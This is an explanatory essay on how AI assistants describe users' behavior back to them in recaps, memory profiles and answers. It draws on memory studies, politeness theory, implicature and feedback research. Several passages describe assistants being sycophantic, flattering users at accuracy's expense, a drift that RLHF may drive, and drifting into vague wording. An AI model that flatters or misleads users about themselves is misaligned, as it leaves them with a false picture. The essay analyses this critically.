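# How AI assistants should describe a user's behavior back to them

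## How assistants come to describe their users

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude keep records of what people type into them, and they increasingly use those records to tell users about their own behavior and character. A characterization is any statement an assistant makes to a user about what that user does or is like, for example, that most of their questions come after ten at night or that they are a natural strategist. Characterizations are difficult to word mostly because a true one can still insult the user, and a user may be pleased by one that the record doesn't support.

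Characterizations reach users in five settings:

- Recaps sum up a user's activity over a period. Anthropic's *See your monthly recap*, a help page for Claude, describes one that opens with a headline and a paragraph about the user's month.
- Usage reports give figures, such as the number of conversations or the busiest hour. A recap often has one inside it.
- A memory profile is the summary of a user that an assistant stores and draws on in later conversations. ChatGPT builds its profile through a background process that combines many chats, according to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, and users can read and correct a version of it.
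- Answers to "describe me" come at the user's own request. The Star's *4 prompts that can tell you what chatbots really know about you* (2026), a column by Brian X. Chen, is a guide to asking.
- Remarks in passing arrive inside an answer to some other question.

Assistants sometimes describe users in passing, and these descriptions are easy to miss. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), a release announcement, shows two models' answers to a person who asks why they can't find love in San Francisco. The older model first tells the person "you're not broken". OpenAI calls that line unhelpful and concedes that the older model could make unwarranted assumptions about a user's intent or emotions. But the newer answer, which OpenAI presents as an improvement, also tells the person what they "tend to want", including authenticity and depth. This description is more flattering, but the person didn't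 ask for it either.

### How a model produces a characterization

Usually, a model summarizes logs or individual chats, software pools the summaries, and a model is prompted to turn them into a narrative.

Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, built a research tool that shows the early stages of this process. It reads a person's exported ChatGPT history and extracts factual records, each linked to the message behind it. It then compares these records with related older ones and generates inferences, each with a confidence figure. In the paper's illustration, a woman asks for help with a sick-leave note to her manager, mentions waking up with a fever again, and says she can still send a client handoff that night. From this the tool generates the inference "May Feel Work Pressure While Sick", at 78% confidence. The inference may well be right, but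 the woman never said it, and Monteiro and colleagues argue that an interface should keep such inferences separate from factual records like "asked for help with a sick-leave note".

A recap adds the narrative stage, in which the model has to write a headline about a person and needs a theme for it. If the model has only summaries by this point, it can't check the theme against the chats. Anthropic warns users that both the percentages and the narrative in its recap can be wrong.

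Assistants usually describe their users without being asked. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 entries from ChatGPT's memory, which users had obtained under European data-protection law and donated. Only 84 entries (4%) followed a message with a detectable instruction to remember or forget something, and ChatGPT wrote the rest unprompted. Of all the entries, 52% contained something about the user's mental life, such as a wish or a fear.

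Most of the entries were faithful to what people had typed. A second model judged 77% to be direct statements or paraphrases of the user's words, 14% to be logical inferences, and 9% to be weakly supported or unsupported. Some entries fell into that last group because the judge couldn't see files that users had uploaded. The 65 people with entries had an average of about 32 each. If the 9% figure is accurate, roughly three entries per profile were weakly supported or unsupported.

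### Where errors enter

A model sees the text of a request but has to guess why the user made it. In data from Dash and colleagues, one user typed "Give me bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT stored "User likes Nirvana." That is a reasonable guess, but the request might have been for a friend's birthday playlist. Monteiro and colleagues interviewed people who had seen worse guesses. One had pasted in a job description, and the tool mistook a detail of the job for a fact about the applicant. Another wanted to reply, "Like, I only asked you one time," after the tool described a single request as an ongoing habit.

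An early misreading may also spread to later entries. Dash and colleagues found that 47% of an entry's words already appeared in the user's latest message, and 84% appeared in the user's whole history, including earlier memories. They suggest that old entries influence new ones. The evidence for this is weak, because a longer text will match more words whatever the cause, but the influence is plausible enough to worry about.

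Reading motive from behavior is a harder problem, and more text doesn't obviously solve it. In *Seeing Is Not Knowing*, Ding, Zelazny and colleagues (2026) gave ten models the private Instagram messages of 80 adolescents with a history of depression or suicidal thoughts and behaviors, about 2.41 million messages, and had them predict how the adolescents had answered eight questionnaires. The models did better on things that leave traces in messages, such as bad experiences with peers, than on how the adolescents perceived their experiences. Social support was the clearest case. The models often treated a supportive exchange as evidence that the adolescent felt supported, even when the adolescent had reported otherwise. An assistant could make the same mistake with late-night messages, which show that someone was awake but not whether using the phone made them sleep less.

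A subtler failure was that predicted scores could be close to the reported ones without identifying which adolescents were having more trouble. This is roughly what happens when a model predicts a score near the average for everybody. A description can likewise look accurate without being specific to the person.

The sample is unusual, and people may explain themselves more to an assistant than to friends, so the gap could be narrower in assistant chats. But if that many private messages don't show whether a person feels supported, a few months of chats about projects probably won't show why the person stopped working on them.

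The record can also have gaps. Anthropic's recap skips incognito chats, conversations that use a health integration, and all activity in Claude Code and Claude Cowork, the company's tools for programming and for longer office tasks. A programmer who plans in chat and builds in Claude Code could get a recap that shows the plans but not the work that followed. Privacy protections can also leave gaps. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* explains that Claude does not store health and other sensitive subjects in memory by default. That seems like the right default, but if someone dropped several projects because of an illness, the profile may include the projects without the illness. Users can't always find such gaps by checking, since OpenAI notes that ChatGPT's memory summary may not include every detail that the memory can draw on.

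### From a count to a diagnosis

A hypothetical user starts 20 projects in three months and finishes 4. The assistant logs every start and finish, so nobody disputes the numbers.

The assistant could make four kinds of statements about this user, each claiming more than the last from the same record. An observation is a statement the record can confirm directly, such as a count or a date. A pattern statement summarizes repeated behavior without characterizing the person. A trait label uses an adjective or a noun to say what kind of person the user is. A diagnostic label applies a clinical term to the user, such as "ADHD" or "narcissistic".

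| Description | Rung | Asserts | Implies | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You started 20 projects and finished 4" | Observation | Two counts | Finishing was the aim, and 4 is few | Which projects, how large, why the others stopped |
| "You often move on before a project is finished" | Pattern statement | The user repeatedly leaves projects incomplete | A habit, likely to continue | The 4 finished projects, and any reason for leaving the rest |
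| "You explore widely before you settle" | Pattern statement with a motive added | The user tries many things and then commits | The other 16 were a search, and the search worked | That 16 projects are unfinished |
| "You are a fearless explorer" | Trait label | The user is bold and curious by nature | Admiration | Both counts |
| "You are a quitter" | Trait label | The user gives up, as a matter of character | Blame, and a forecast about the next project | The 4 finished projects, and any good reason to stop |
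| "This looks like ADHD" | Diagnostic label | The behavior resembles a clinical condition | Something is wrong with the user | Nearly everything a clinician would ask about |

"You explore widely before you settle" is misleading. It sounds as modest as the sentence above it in the table, and it is kinder, but "explore" implies a purpose and "before you settle" implies an outcome, and the log contains neither. The user may have been exploring, or they may have run out of money or lost interest 16 times.

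The hedge in "This looks like ADHD" doesn't help much, because the assistant is still applying the category, only with less certainty. A clinician who assesses someone for ADHD asks whether the difficulties go back to childhood and whether they appear in more than one part of the person's life, and an assistant can't answer either question from three months of project logs.

Even an accurate count can mislead. Suppose the user started 20 projects at an even pace over 13 weeks, and each takes 8 weeks to complete. Only the projects started in the first 5 weeks, about 8 of them, could be finished by now, and the user has finished 4 of those. "You started 20 projects and finished 4" is true, but a reader will infer a success rate of one in five.

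Trait labels do badly when researchers check them against people's own reports. *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real World Conversations?* (2025) had models predict people's answers to a short personality questionnaire. One item, "does a thorough job", is close to what one would want to know about the user with 20 projects. Scores on that item were near zero, at 0.15 for one model and 0.024 for another. The paper's explanation is that people often imply such a trait in open-ended answers but seldom state it.

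Memory systems may nonetheless favor lasting descriptions. Dash and colleagues borrow a continuum from personality psychology that runs from passing states to stable traits, with durable goals and ways of adapting in between. Among the ChatGPT entries that touched on mental life, 73% recorded a desire and only 14% an emotion. Few of these are trait labels, but keeping whatever will be useful later favors recording an event as a disposition, as happened with the request for bands like Nirvana.

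### Accuracy, connotation and omission

A description can go wrong in three separate ways. It can be inaccurate, asserting something false. It can have the wrong connotations, which are the approval, blame or associations that a word carries beyond the facts it states. It can also omit facts that a reader needs to understand it.

"You finished 4 of 20 projects" and "you left 16 of 20 projects unfinished" state the same fact with different connotations. "You finished 4 projects" is accurate and pleasant, but it omits the 20. Softer wording alone isn't enough. An assistant that replaces "quitter" with "fearless explorer" improves the connotation but not the accuracy, because the log is no more evidence of courage than of weak character.

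Some words stigmatize a person as well as blame them, by marking them as part of a group that others look down on. Whether "ADHD" stigmatizes depends a good deal on who hears it. One user may find the word a relief, and another may dread a colleague seeing it.

Models are known to be sycophantic, meaning they tend to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. A sycophantic model might tell the user with 20 projects, "You are a fearless explorer."

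Training is one suspected reason that assistants describe users flatteringly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers, and developers train the model toward the answers people prefer. If people prefer a flattering description to a plain one, this training can reward flattery.

### Who reads it, and who asked

The effect of a description depends on who can see it. "You started 20 projects and finished 4" may help a user who reads it privately but hurt them if their manager can see it too. Monteiro and colleagues asked 18 ChatGPT users to rate their comfort with specific inferences on a five-point scale. The average was 3.75 if the AI platform used the inference to improve conversations, 2.58 for advertisers, and 2.34 for outside tools that would act on it. The study is small, but the gap between the platform and the other recipients was the largest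 effect in those ratings.

The model also uses the memory profile to generate later responses. If the profile includes "gives up easily", that phrase can shape advice months later, in conversations where the user never sees it and so has no chance to dispute it.

Whether the user asked for criticism also matters. A user who types "be blunt, what am I doing wrong?" has agreed to hear something unflattering, and an assistant that answers "you often move on before a project is finished" takes the request seriously. But the request doesn't give the assistant any more evidence for "you are a quitter." A user who wanted help naming project number 21 hasn't agreed to any criticism, and may find even an accurate count of their projects intrusive.

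## Theories of why a true description can hurt or mislead

A user who started 20 projects and finished 4 probably already knows both numbers, at least roughly. If it still hurts when an assistant repeats them, something other than the information must be the cause. One explanation from sociology is that knowing something about yourself is different from having someone bring it up.

### Face

*Interaction Ritual* (Goffman, 1967) defines face as "the positive social value a person effectively claims for himself" in an encounter. People make this claim through their actions, so someone who asks for help planning a 21st project is presenting themselves as a person who carries out projects. Goffman describes people as "in wrong face" when information comes out that doesn't fit the image they are presenting. Telling this user how many projects they have left unfinished would put them in that position.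 The same count would do less harm in a review the user requested, because the user would then be presenting themselves as someone taking stock.

According to Goffman, people feel hurt when an encounter gives them a worse image of themselves than they expected, and good when it gives them a better one. They have few feelings about an image they have long taken for granted, so a user who jokes about their abandoned projects may not mind being told how many there are. Flattery can also cause problems on this account, because Goffman thought that people who take on an image are then expected to live up to it. A user described as a "fearless explorer" would have to explain why they want to spend a cautious year on one project.

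Goffman was writing about people, but the encounters he describes include mediated ones, and the evidence that supports a person's face can come from "impersonal agencies" as well as from other people. A log could be one of these, much as a bathroom scale can embarrass someone who is alone with it. The mutual protection he describes is harder to apply to software, which has no face to lose. People usually let one another's presentations stand, partly because they identify with one another's feelings. Developers have to build that restraint into an assistant.

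Brown and Levinson's *Politeness* (1987) uses the concept of face to explain how people word their remarks. It divides face into positive face, the wish that others approve of one's self-image, and negative face, the wish to act without interference. A face-threatening act is a remark that goes against either wish. "You are a quitter" threatens positive face, while an unrequested comment on someone's work habits threatens negative face, even when it is kind. Brown and Levinson count compliments among the acts that can put pressure on a hearer.

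A speaker with a threatening thing to say can choose among five strategies:

- Say it baldly: "You finished 4 of 20 projects."
- Soften it with friendliness: "You had a lot of good ideas this spring, and 4 of the 20 are done."
- Soften it with deference: "You may not want this now, but 16 projects are still open."
- Hint: "Some people keep a list of open projects."
- Leave it out.

The heavier the threat, the further down this list the speaker is supposed to go. Hoebe (2001), in *Predicting Politeness Strategies in English Conversation*, sets out Brown and Levinson's sum for the weight:

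W = D(S, H) + P(H, S) + R

D is the social distance between the speaker (S) and the hearer (H), P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how serious the imposition is in their culture. Hoebe scored D and P from 0 to 3 and R from 1 to 3, so a small remark between close friends weighs 1 and a serious imposition on a powerful stranger weighs 9.

Hoebe then compared the predicted weights with the politeness that characters used in three of Tom Stoppard's radio plays. The correlation was 0.85, but Hoebe had multiplied both sides by each character's number of utterances, which by itself raises a correlation. In scenes where a character had fewer than ten utterances, the predictions differed significantly from what the characters did. In longer scenes they didn't, though the longest group had only 11 cases. Most remarks in a recap are a sentence or two long, and the formula did worst at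 short lengths, so it is more useful as a checklist than as a measurement.

### Distance and power when the speaker is software

Researchers don't agree on what distance means even between people. Spencer-Oatey (1996), in *Reconsidering power and distance*, found that linguists had used the word for social similarity, frequency of contact, length of acquaintance, familiarity, like-mindedness and affection. These tend to occur together between old friends, but not between a user and an assistant. The user may have talked to the assistant every day for a year, and it may have a long memory profile of them, but the two have no common background. The user also knows nothing comparable about the assistant, so the relationship doesn't fit Brown and Levinson's definition of distance as symmetric.

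People also infer from a speaker's wording how close the speaker is to the listener. Spencer-Oatey describes an experiment by the psychologist Thomas Holtgraves in which people read short scenes, such as one where a woman asks what somebody thinks of her new dress. Readers inferred the most closeness and liking from a direct, true reply ("I don't think it looks very good on you"), less from an evasive reply, and least from an irrelevant one. A blunt assistant might therefore seem like a friend, or like a stranger who presumes to be one. The experiment doesn't show which, because all its speakers were human.

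Brown and Levinson define power (P) as the degree to which the hearer can impose their own plans and self-evaluation at the speaker's expense. Users have a good deal of this power over an assistant, since they can correct it, delete its memory or cancel the subscription. A high P calls for deference, but an assistant that defers to users about what they are like is close to being sycophantic. The developer also has power, because it decides what the profile emphasizes and how later answers use it.

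The formula is also a bad rule of conduct. The weight falls when the hearer has less power, so the speaker has less reason to be careful. Goffman cites a civil servant who explained that a junior clerk can be dismissed without regard for their feelings, while a top official's feelings are a main consideration. That may be how people behave, but an employee whose manager can read their usage report needs more care than a customer who can cancel, and the formula implies the opposite.

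Designers can avoid the problem of deciding how distant or powerful a device is by fixing its level of politeness in advance. *Polite or Direct?* (2022) did this with a talking smart display for older adults, comprising a direct version and a polite one. For the polite version, it matched each of seven kinds of utterance, such as requests, comments and suggestions, to the face needs it raised.

For a given user and assistant, D and P are the same for all six descriptions. Only R changes, and Brown and Levinson's sum includes no method for determining it. A large part of R must be what the user takes the description to mean.

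### What a remark conveys beyond its words

The philosopher Paul Grice called this extra meaning implicature. He argued that listeners assume a speaker is cooperating, meaning that the speaker is being truthful, relevant, clear and as informative as the occasion requires. When a remark seems to fall short of that, listeners look for an unstated meaning that would explain it. In Grice's best-known example, a teacher writes a reference for a student who wants a philosophy job, and mentions only that the student's English is excellent and their attendance regular. Both statements are true. The reader concludes that the student is no good at philosophy, because the teacher would have mentioned anything better.

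"You started 20 projects and finished 4" works in a similar way. The assistant could have mentioned anything from three months of activity, so when it mentions these two numbers together, the user assumes the gap between them matters and infers that they should have finished more. That inference may be wrong, because the recap may list starts and finishes for every user. But users can't easily tell a template from a judgment, and will tend to assume it's a judgment.

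Praise can hurt in the same way. If a user asks how their projects are going and the assistant replies that they choose excellent project names, the user will probably react much like the reader of the reference.

Grice pointed out that a speaker can cancel a conversational implicature without contradiction. If most of the 20 projects are too recent to be finished, the assistant can add a clause saying so, and the user then has no reason to infer a low success rate from the count. To do this, the assistant has to know how long the projects take.

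### Why an adjective sounds permanent

Semin and Fiedler (1988), in *The Cognitive Functions of Linguistic Categories in Describing Persons*, proposed what psychologists now call the linguistic category model. The model orders the words people use to describe one another from concrete to abstract, and an assistant could use any of its four classes to describe one evening in a user's project log. "You closed the file" uses a descriptive action verb, which names a physical act. "You abandoned the project" uses an interpretive action verb, which interprets the act. "You dislike finishing things" uses a state verb, which reports something in the user's mind. "You are unreliable" uses an adjective and no longer refers to what happened that evening.

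Semin and Fiedler had 80 students rate 72 such words in very short sentences, with each student rating half the words. The students judged adjectives to reveal the most about the person, describe the most lasting quality, be the most likely to start an argument, and give the least information about any particular situation. They rated descriptive action verbs the opposite way on all four measures. The ratings alone were enough to classify 61 of the 72 words correctly.

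A trait label such as "you are unreliable" can hurt or mislead even when it is true, probably because it leaves out when the behavior began and what would end it. A sentence about an action describes a particular occasion, while an adjective classifies the person relative to other people. Semin and Fiedler also suggest that lasting qualities can't be controlled. If readers make that connection, a trait label implies that trying harder won't help much.

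Another experiment suggests that an adjective can also lead people to assume other traits with similar meanings. Ninety students read a sketch of an extravert, an introvert or a schemer at a seminar, a party or a business deal, and rated how likely the person was to do or be various things. Other students rated how similar the words were in meaning. The average correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.39 for adjectives and 0.05 for descriptive action verbs, so the students' beliefs about which traits go together partly followed the similarity of the words. A reader who accepts "quitter" may therefore add "lazy" and "unreliable" without any evidence from the log. The effect is modest, and it varied a lot between sketches and settings.

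The model fits the six descriptions imperfectly. Semin and Fiedler left out nouns, although they acknowledged that a noun used the way "quitter" is here may behave like an adjective. Their sentences also had no adverbs. "You often move on" has an action verb, but "often" makes the sentence describe a habit rather than a single occasion.

An assistant can also flatter by describing a user's successes in more abstract words than their failures. Fiedler et al. (2003) discuss the linguistic intergroup bias, a tendency to describe the good deeds of one's own group, and the bad deeds of other groups, in more abstract words. An assistant would do something similar for a user if it wrote, "You are a gifted designer. Two projects ended in May." Each sentence could be fair, but together they present the success as a trait and the failures as events. *Using abstract language signals power* also links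 abstract speech to an impression of power, so an assistant that describes users in terms of traits could sound as if it had the standing to judge them.

### Wanting praise and wanting recognition

People already have opinions of themselves when they hear a description of their behavior. Psychologists call the wish for favorable information about oneself "self-enhancement." William Swann's theory of self-verification holds that people also want others to see them as they see themselves, even when they have a low opinion of themselves. Swann argues that a stable self-view makes life predictable, and that people deal with each other more smoothly when they agree about who each person is.

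Praise satisfies both self-enhancement and self-verification when users think well of themselves. The two motives conflict when a user thinks, "I never finish anything." Self-enhancement theory predicts that this user will enjoy being called a "fearless explorer". Self-verification theory predicts that they'll distrust the compliment and feel better understood by "you often move on before a project is finished". Swann and colleagues proposed that both theories could be right, because self-enhancement shapes how people feel about a description and self-verification shapes whether they think it's accurate. The user might then enjoy the compliment without believing it. If so, a developer could get opposite answers about the same sentence by asking "did you like this?" and "is this you?"

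People who want to feel understood or flattered don't necessarily want an accurate description. A depressed user may feel recognized by the word "quitter" even when the log shows an ordinary completion rate. An assistant that confirms the label to make them feel understood is making the same mistake as one that flatters them.

### Labels that bring expectations with them

Telling a user "This looks like ADHD" raises a different problem, because the user already has beliefs about how others treat people with a diagnosis. The sociologist Bruce Link and colleagues built modified labeling theory around those beliefs. Many people learn early in life to expect that others will reject or look down on those with a mental illness. This belief has little effect on them until they are diagnosed and begin to expect the same treatment themselves. They may then hide the diagnosis, avoid company or try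 to educate others, and hiding and avoidance can lead to the loss of friends, work and self-esteem. Earlier labeling theorists had argued that the label could itself produce lasting mental illness, but modified labeling theory doesn't depend on that claim.

Under Link's theory, a label can do harm even in a private chat, because the user's own expectations are enough to cause it. This is true of accurate labels too, since the theory applies equally to correct and mistaken diagnoses. A clinician's correct diagnosis can at least lead to treatment, while an assistant's guess may trigger the same expectations without leading to treatment. It's less clear that an assistant's guess has enough authority to trigger them. The theory grew out of research on people who had received psychiatric treatment, and some users will dismiss an assistant's opinion.

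The predictions for the six descriptions are as follows.

| Description | Face | Implicature | Word class | Self-image | Stigma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You started 20 projects and finished 4" | Mild threat, greater if unrequested | You should have finished more | Action verbs: temporary and checkable | Fits users who know they leave things open | Little |
| "You often move on before a project is finished" | Moderate threat | It will happen again | Action verb made general by "often" | Fits users who think they're restless | Little |
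| "You explore widely before you settle" | Slight threat | The unfinished projects had a purpose | Action verbs with a motive built in | Pleases most, but not users who think they drift | Little |
| "You are a fearless explorer" | Approval, with an image to live up to | The record is impressive | Trait: lasting and disputable | Pleases most, convinces fewer | Little |
| "You are a quitter" | Severe threat | Don't expect the next one to be finished | Trait: lasting and disputable | Hurts most, though some will agree | Blame, but no clinical category |
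| "This looks like ADHD" | Severe threat for some, relief for others | You should get this checked | Category: lasting | Depends on whether the user suspected it | Depends on the treatment the user expects |

The theories differ most on praise. Face theory and self-enhancement theory favor calling a user a "fearless explorer", while self-verification theory predicts trouble if the user thinks badly of themselves. Under the linguistic category model, "fearless explorer" has the same problem as "quitter", because both labels infer a lasting quality from three months of project logs.

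### A speaker who weighs three goals

Yoon, Tessler and colleagues (2020), in *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals*, put several of these pressures into one equation. In their example, Bob recites a poem and asks Ann how it was. Ann wants to inform Bob, to please Bob, and to come across as someone who cares about honesty and kindness. The value to Ann of any sentence is

total utility = a × informing + b × pleasing + c × appearing well-meaning − cost

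where a, b and c are the weights Ann gives to the three goals. Informing is the natural logarithm of the probability that Bob assigns to the truth after hearing the sentence. Pleasing is the average value to Bob of what Bob now believes, whether or not it is true. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (2021) traces this term to Brown and Levinson's account of face. Appearing well-meaning is the logarithm of the probability that Bob assigns to Ann's having the mix of motives that Ann wants to project. The cost rises with the length of the sentence. Ann usually picks the sentence with the highest total, but not always.

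The model works out how Ann will appear in steps. It starts with a listener who takes words literally, then adds a speaker who balances informing and pleasing that listener. It then adds a second listener, who infers both the truth and the speaker's motives from a sentence. Ann chooses her words with this more suspicious listener in mind. If she calls the poem amazing, Bob can't tell whether it was good or she was being nice. "Terrible" is easier to interpret, because she wouldn't say it to be nice. Users who expect assistants to flatter them can discount praise in the same way, and then "fearless explorer" conveys little even when the log supports it.

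Yoon and colleagues tested the model on 202 people in the United States. Each read 12 scenes that gave the true quality of a performance, from zero to three hearts, and whether the speaker wanted to be informative, kind or both. They then chose what the speaker would say, combining "it was" or "it wasn't" with "terrible", "bad", "good" or "amazing". When the performance was bad and the speaker wanted to be both informative and kind, people chose phrases like "it wasn't terrible". The full model explained 97% of the variance in their choices, compared with 96% without the pleasing term and 92% without the appearance term. In a comparison that penalizes flexible models, the full model still beat the next best by a factor of at least 50,000.

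When the speaker wanted to be both informative and kind, the best-fitting weights were 0.54 for appearing well-meaning, 0.36 for informing and 0.11 for pleasing. On these figures, a vague answer does more for the speaker's image than for the listener's feelings. This is a concern for anyone designing a tactful assistant, because its vague answers would protect the developer's image. The evidence is limited because participants were guessing what a character would say, choosing from eight phrases. People may also use polite phrases out of habit, so *Bounded Rationality Limits Pragmatic Optimization in Politeness* adds community convention to the speaker's calculation. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) has since fitted the model to language models.

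### The model applied to the 20 projects

A simplified version shows when an assistant would choose each kind of description. It drops the appearance and cost terms, which leaves the balance between kindness and information in an earlier model, *Talking with tact*:

utility = ln P(true state | sentence) + w × expected value to the listener

Here w is how much the assistant cares about pleasing the user relative to informing them. Suppose the user's completion rate can be low, medium or high, worth 0, 1 and 2 to the user respectively, and is actually low. The table lists what a listener with no other information would believe after each sentence. These beliefs are invented for illustration.

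| Sentence | Belief in low, medium, high | ln P(true state) | Expected value | Utility at w = 1 | At w = 2 | At w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "You started 20 projects and finished 4" | .90, .08, .02 | −0.11 | 0.12 | **0.01** | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| "You explore widely before you settle" | .40, .40, .20 | −0.92 | 0.80 | −0.12 | **0.68** | 1.48 |
| "You are a fearless explorer" | .10, .40, .50 | −2.30 | 1.40 | −0.90 | 0.50 | **1.90** |

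The count has the highest utility when w is below about 1.19, the vague sentence when w is between about 1.19 and 2.31, and flattery when w is higher. The first threshold is where the utilities of the count and the vague sentence are equal: −0.105 + 0.12w = −0.916 + 0.80w, which gives w = 0.811 / 0.68, or about 1.19. *The alignment model of indirect communication* writes the same trade-off as shares that add up to one. In that form, the vague sentence has the highest utility once pleasing gets about 54% of the weight, and flattery does once pleasing gets about 70%.

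Different beliefs would move these thresholds, and some would remove the middle range. But it makes sense that an assistant that cares a little more about pleasing people becomes vague before it says anything false, so its developer might not notice the change. RLHF could also raise w without anyone choosing to.

So far the assistant can please the user only by making them believe something better than the truth, but it can also add a fact that makes the truth easier to accept. Suppose the log shows that the 4 finished projects were the only ones with a deadline, and the assistant writes, "You started 20 projects and finished 4, and those were the 4 with a deadline." The user's beliefs about completion stay at .90, .08 and .02. But a low rate is less discouraging when there is something to try, so let the value of believing the rate is low be 0.5 instead of 0. The expected value rises from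 0.12 to 0.57 with no loss of information. The vague sentence now never scores highest, and flattery does only when w is above about 2.65.

The added fact has to be useful as well as true. "You started 20 projects and finished 4, and you worked in six programming languages" might cheer the user up too, but it changes the subject. The deadline clause also implies that deadlines helped, and four projects are weak evidence for that. An assistant could suggest trying a deadline on the next project without claiming to know whether it would help.

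### How candid should an assistant be?

The model doesn't determine what w should be. One answer is zero, which means the assistant describes the behavior plainly and lets the user deal with it. The argument for this is that people can't act on a problem they haven't heard about, and that an assistant that edits the truth for their comfort treats them as fragile without asking them. Plain speech also rules out euphemisms like "you explore widely before you settle", which leaves the user unsure whether they finish things.

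Plain language does less to prevent selective omission. Users rarely want the whole log, so a plain speaker still has to choose what to mention. "You finished 4 of 20" is plain, but it leaves out how recent most of the projects are. Plain speakers may also mistake the harshest wording, such as "you are a quitter", for the most honest.

A more permissive position lets the assistant choose its emphasis as long as it never misleads. In the model, this means setting a minimum for accuracy instead of trading accuracy off against kindness. The developer might require that a listener assign at least 80% probability to the true state, then let the assistant pick the kindest sentence that meets this requirement. In the table, the count alone and the count with the deadline both pass, and the count with the deadline is kinder. On this view, gentle wording is acceptable if the user ends up with the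 same beliefs about the facts. "Four are done and 16 are still open" would probably pass, if 16 really are open.

This rule is harder to apply to omissions, because their effect depends on what the reader already knows. "You finished 4 projects" may mislead nobody in a private recap, since the user remembers the unfinished ones, but it could badly mislead a manager. Twelve monthly recaps could also each emphasize something good and true, yet together give the user a false picture of the year. The company providing the recaps will usually decide what counts as misleading, and it wants users to enjoy them.

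The remaining option is to let users decide how blunt the assistant should be by setting w themselves. This respects what Brown and Levinson call negative face, and it allows for the fact that the same criticism can help one person and upset another. But a user who sets w at 3 gets "fearless explorer" in the example above, and someone who asks for gentleness probably isn't asking for that. Letting users choose the tone seems easier to defend if every description must meet a minimum standard of accuracy.

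Even then, an assistant should treat euphemism and omission differently. A user who has asked for gentle wording can suspect that "you explore widely" is softening something and guess what it is, but nothing in the recap would alert them to a missing fact. If one of the 16 open projects has a client waiting, the assistant can word this gently but should still tell the user.

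## Experiments on feedback and performance

A user who hears that a client is waiting for one of their 16 open projects might finish it that afternoon, or might feel ashamed and avoid the file for another week. Psychologists have run experiments on feedback for about a century and have seen both reactions often enough that nobody should assume an accurate report will help.

### How often feedback backfires

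The best-known evidence is a meta-analysis by Kluger and DeNisi (1996), *The effects of feedback interventions on performance*. It pooled 607 effects from earlier studies of giving people information about their performance, covering 23,663 observations. Feedback improved performance on average, with an effect size of d = 0.41, but more than a third of the interventions made it worse.

The statistic d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary. Suppose people without feedback average 50 points on a test, with a standard deviation of 10. A d of 0.41 then means that people with feedback average 54.1. If the scores follow a bell curve, the typical person with feedback does better than about 66% of the people without it.

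Chance must explain some of the negative results, because the experiments were small, with about 39 observations per effect. If feedback always improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations, and every experiment split 39 people into two roughly equal groups, chance would make roughly one result in ten negative. About a third were negative, which is more than chance would produce, so some of the feedback probably did harm.

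In *The Power of Feedback Revisited*, a later meta-analysis limited to education, Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie (2020) combined 994 effects from 435 studies with more than 61,000 participants and found an average effect of d = 0.48. They warn against treating feedback as a single kind of treatment because the effects varied so much. The size of the effect depended heavily on the information the feedback contained, and effects were larger for cognitive and motor skills than for motivation and behavior. Both findings suggest that "You started 20 projects and finished 4" would probably help less than other feedback, since it contains very little information and would mostly have to work by changing behavior.

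### Where feedback directs attention

In Kluger and DeNisi's explanation, feedback intervention theory, people compare their performance with a standard, such as a deadline or a target score. When they fall short, they can try harder, lower the standard, decide that the feedback is wrong, or give up on the goal. Any of these gets rid of the uncomfortable gap, but only trying harder is likely to improve performance.

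People can attend to only a few of their goals at once, and the theory's central assumption is that feedback changes which ones they attend to. It arranges them in three levels, here with examples from a hypothetical invoicing tool among the user's 16 open projects:

- Task learning concerns the details of how to do the task: "The export function still fails on long files."
- Task motivation concerns the effort to get it done: "The invoicing tool needs about one more day of work."
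- Meta-task processes concern the self and the person's wider goals: "You are a quitter."

Kluger and DeNisi found that feedback tended to help less as it moved attention up this hierarchy, from the task toward the self. According to the theory, this happens for two reasons. A person wondering whether they are a failure has less attention left for the export function. They can also repair their self-image without working on the task, for instance by starting project number 21.

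Praise can cause the same problem. "You are a fearless explorer" draws the user's attention to themselves just as "you are a quitter" does, and it contains nothing they could apply to the invoicing tool.

It is harder to predict where a plain count will direct a user's attention. One user might read "You started 20 projects and finished 4" and think about which project to open next, while another might wonder what kind of person finishes 4 out of 20. This ambiguity is also a problem for the theory, because researchers usually infer where attention went from the wording of the feedback. When feedback fails, they can always conclude afterward that it made people think about themselves. Kluger and DeNisi also concede that the type of task changed the results in ways they didn't understand well.

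### Praising the person or the process

Experiments on praise come closer to testing this idea because they can change a single sentence and keep everything else the same. Mueller and Dweck (1998) did this in six studies of fifth graders, reported in *Praise for Intelligence Can Undermine Children's Motivation and Performance*. After the children solved a set of fairly easy puzzles, the experimenter told them they had done well, then told some that they must be smart at these problems and others that they must have worked hard. The children then did badly on a much harder set, and finally tried a third set about as hard as the first.

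The first study had 128 children. Before the hard puzzles, about two thirds of those told they were smart preferred tasks that would let them look smart, compared with fewer than one in ten of those told they had worked hard. After failing, the children told they were smart were more likely than the others to blame a lack of ability. They also gave up sooner, enjoyed the puzzles less and did worse on the final set.

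The American Federation of Teachers' *Ask the Cognitive Scientist* explains the result by what each sentence implies. If success shows that a child is smart, the child has to keep succeeding to stay smart, and a failure is evidence of not being smart. A child who succeeded by working hard can respond to failure by working harder. Goffman makes a similar point about having to live up to an image, although the image here comes from somebody else.

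Melissa Kamins and Carol Dweck (1999) extended the work to criticism. They had 67 five- and six-year-olds act out tasks that went wrong, then criticized either the child, the result or the child's method. In a second study, 64 children acted out successes and heard the corresponding kinds of praise. All the children then acted out a further task that included a setback. In both studies, children who had heard remarks about themselves rated themselves lower, felt worse and were less inclined to keep trying than those who had heard remarks about their methods.

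In *How praise is harming youth*, Dweck (2016) draws the strong conclusion from these experiments that praising children's intelligence makes their self-esteem fragile. But the younger children only pretended to do the tasks, and each group had only about 22 of them.

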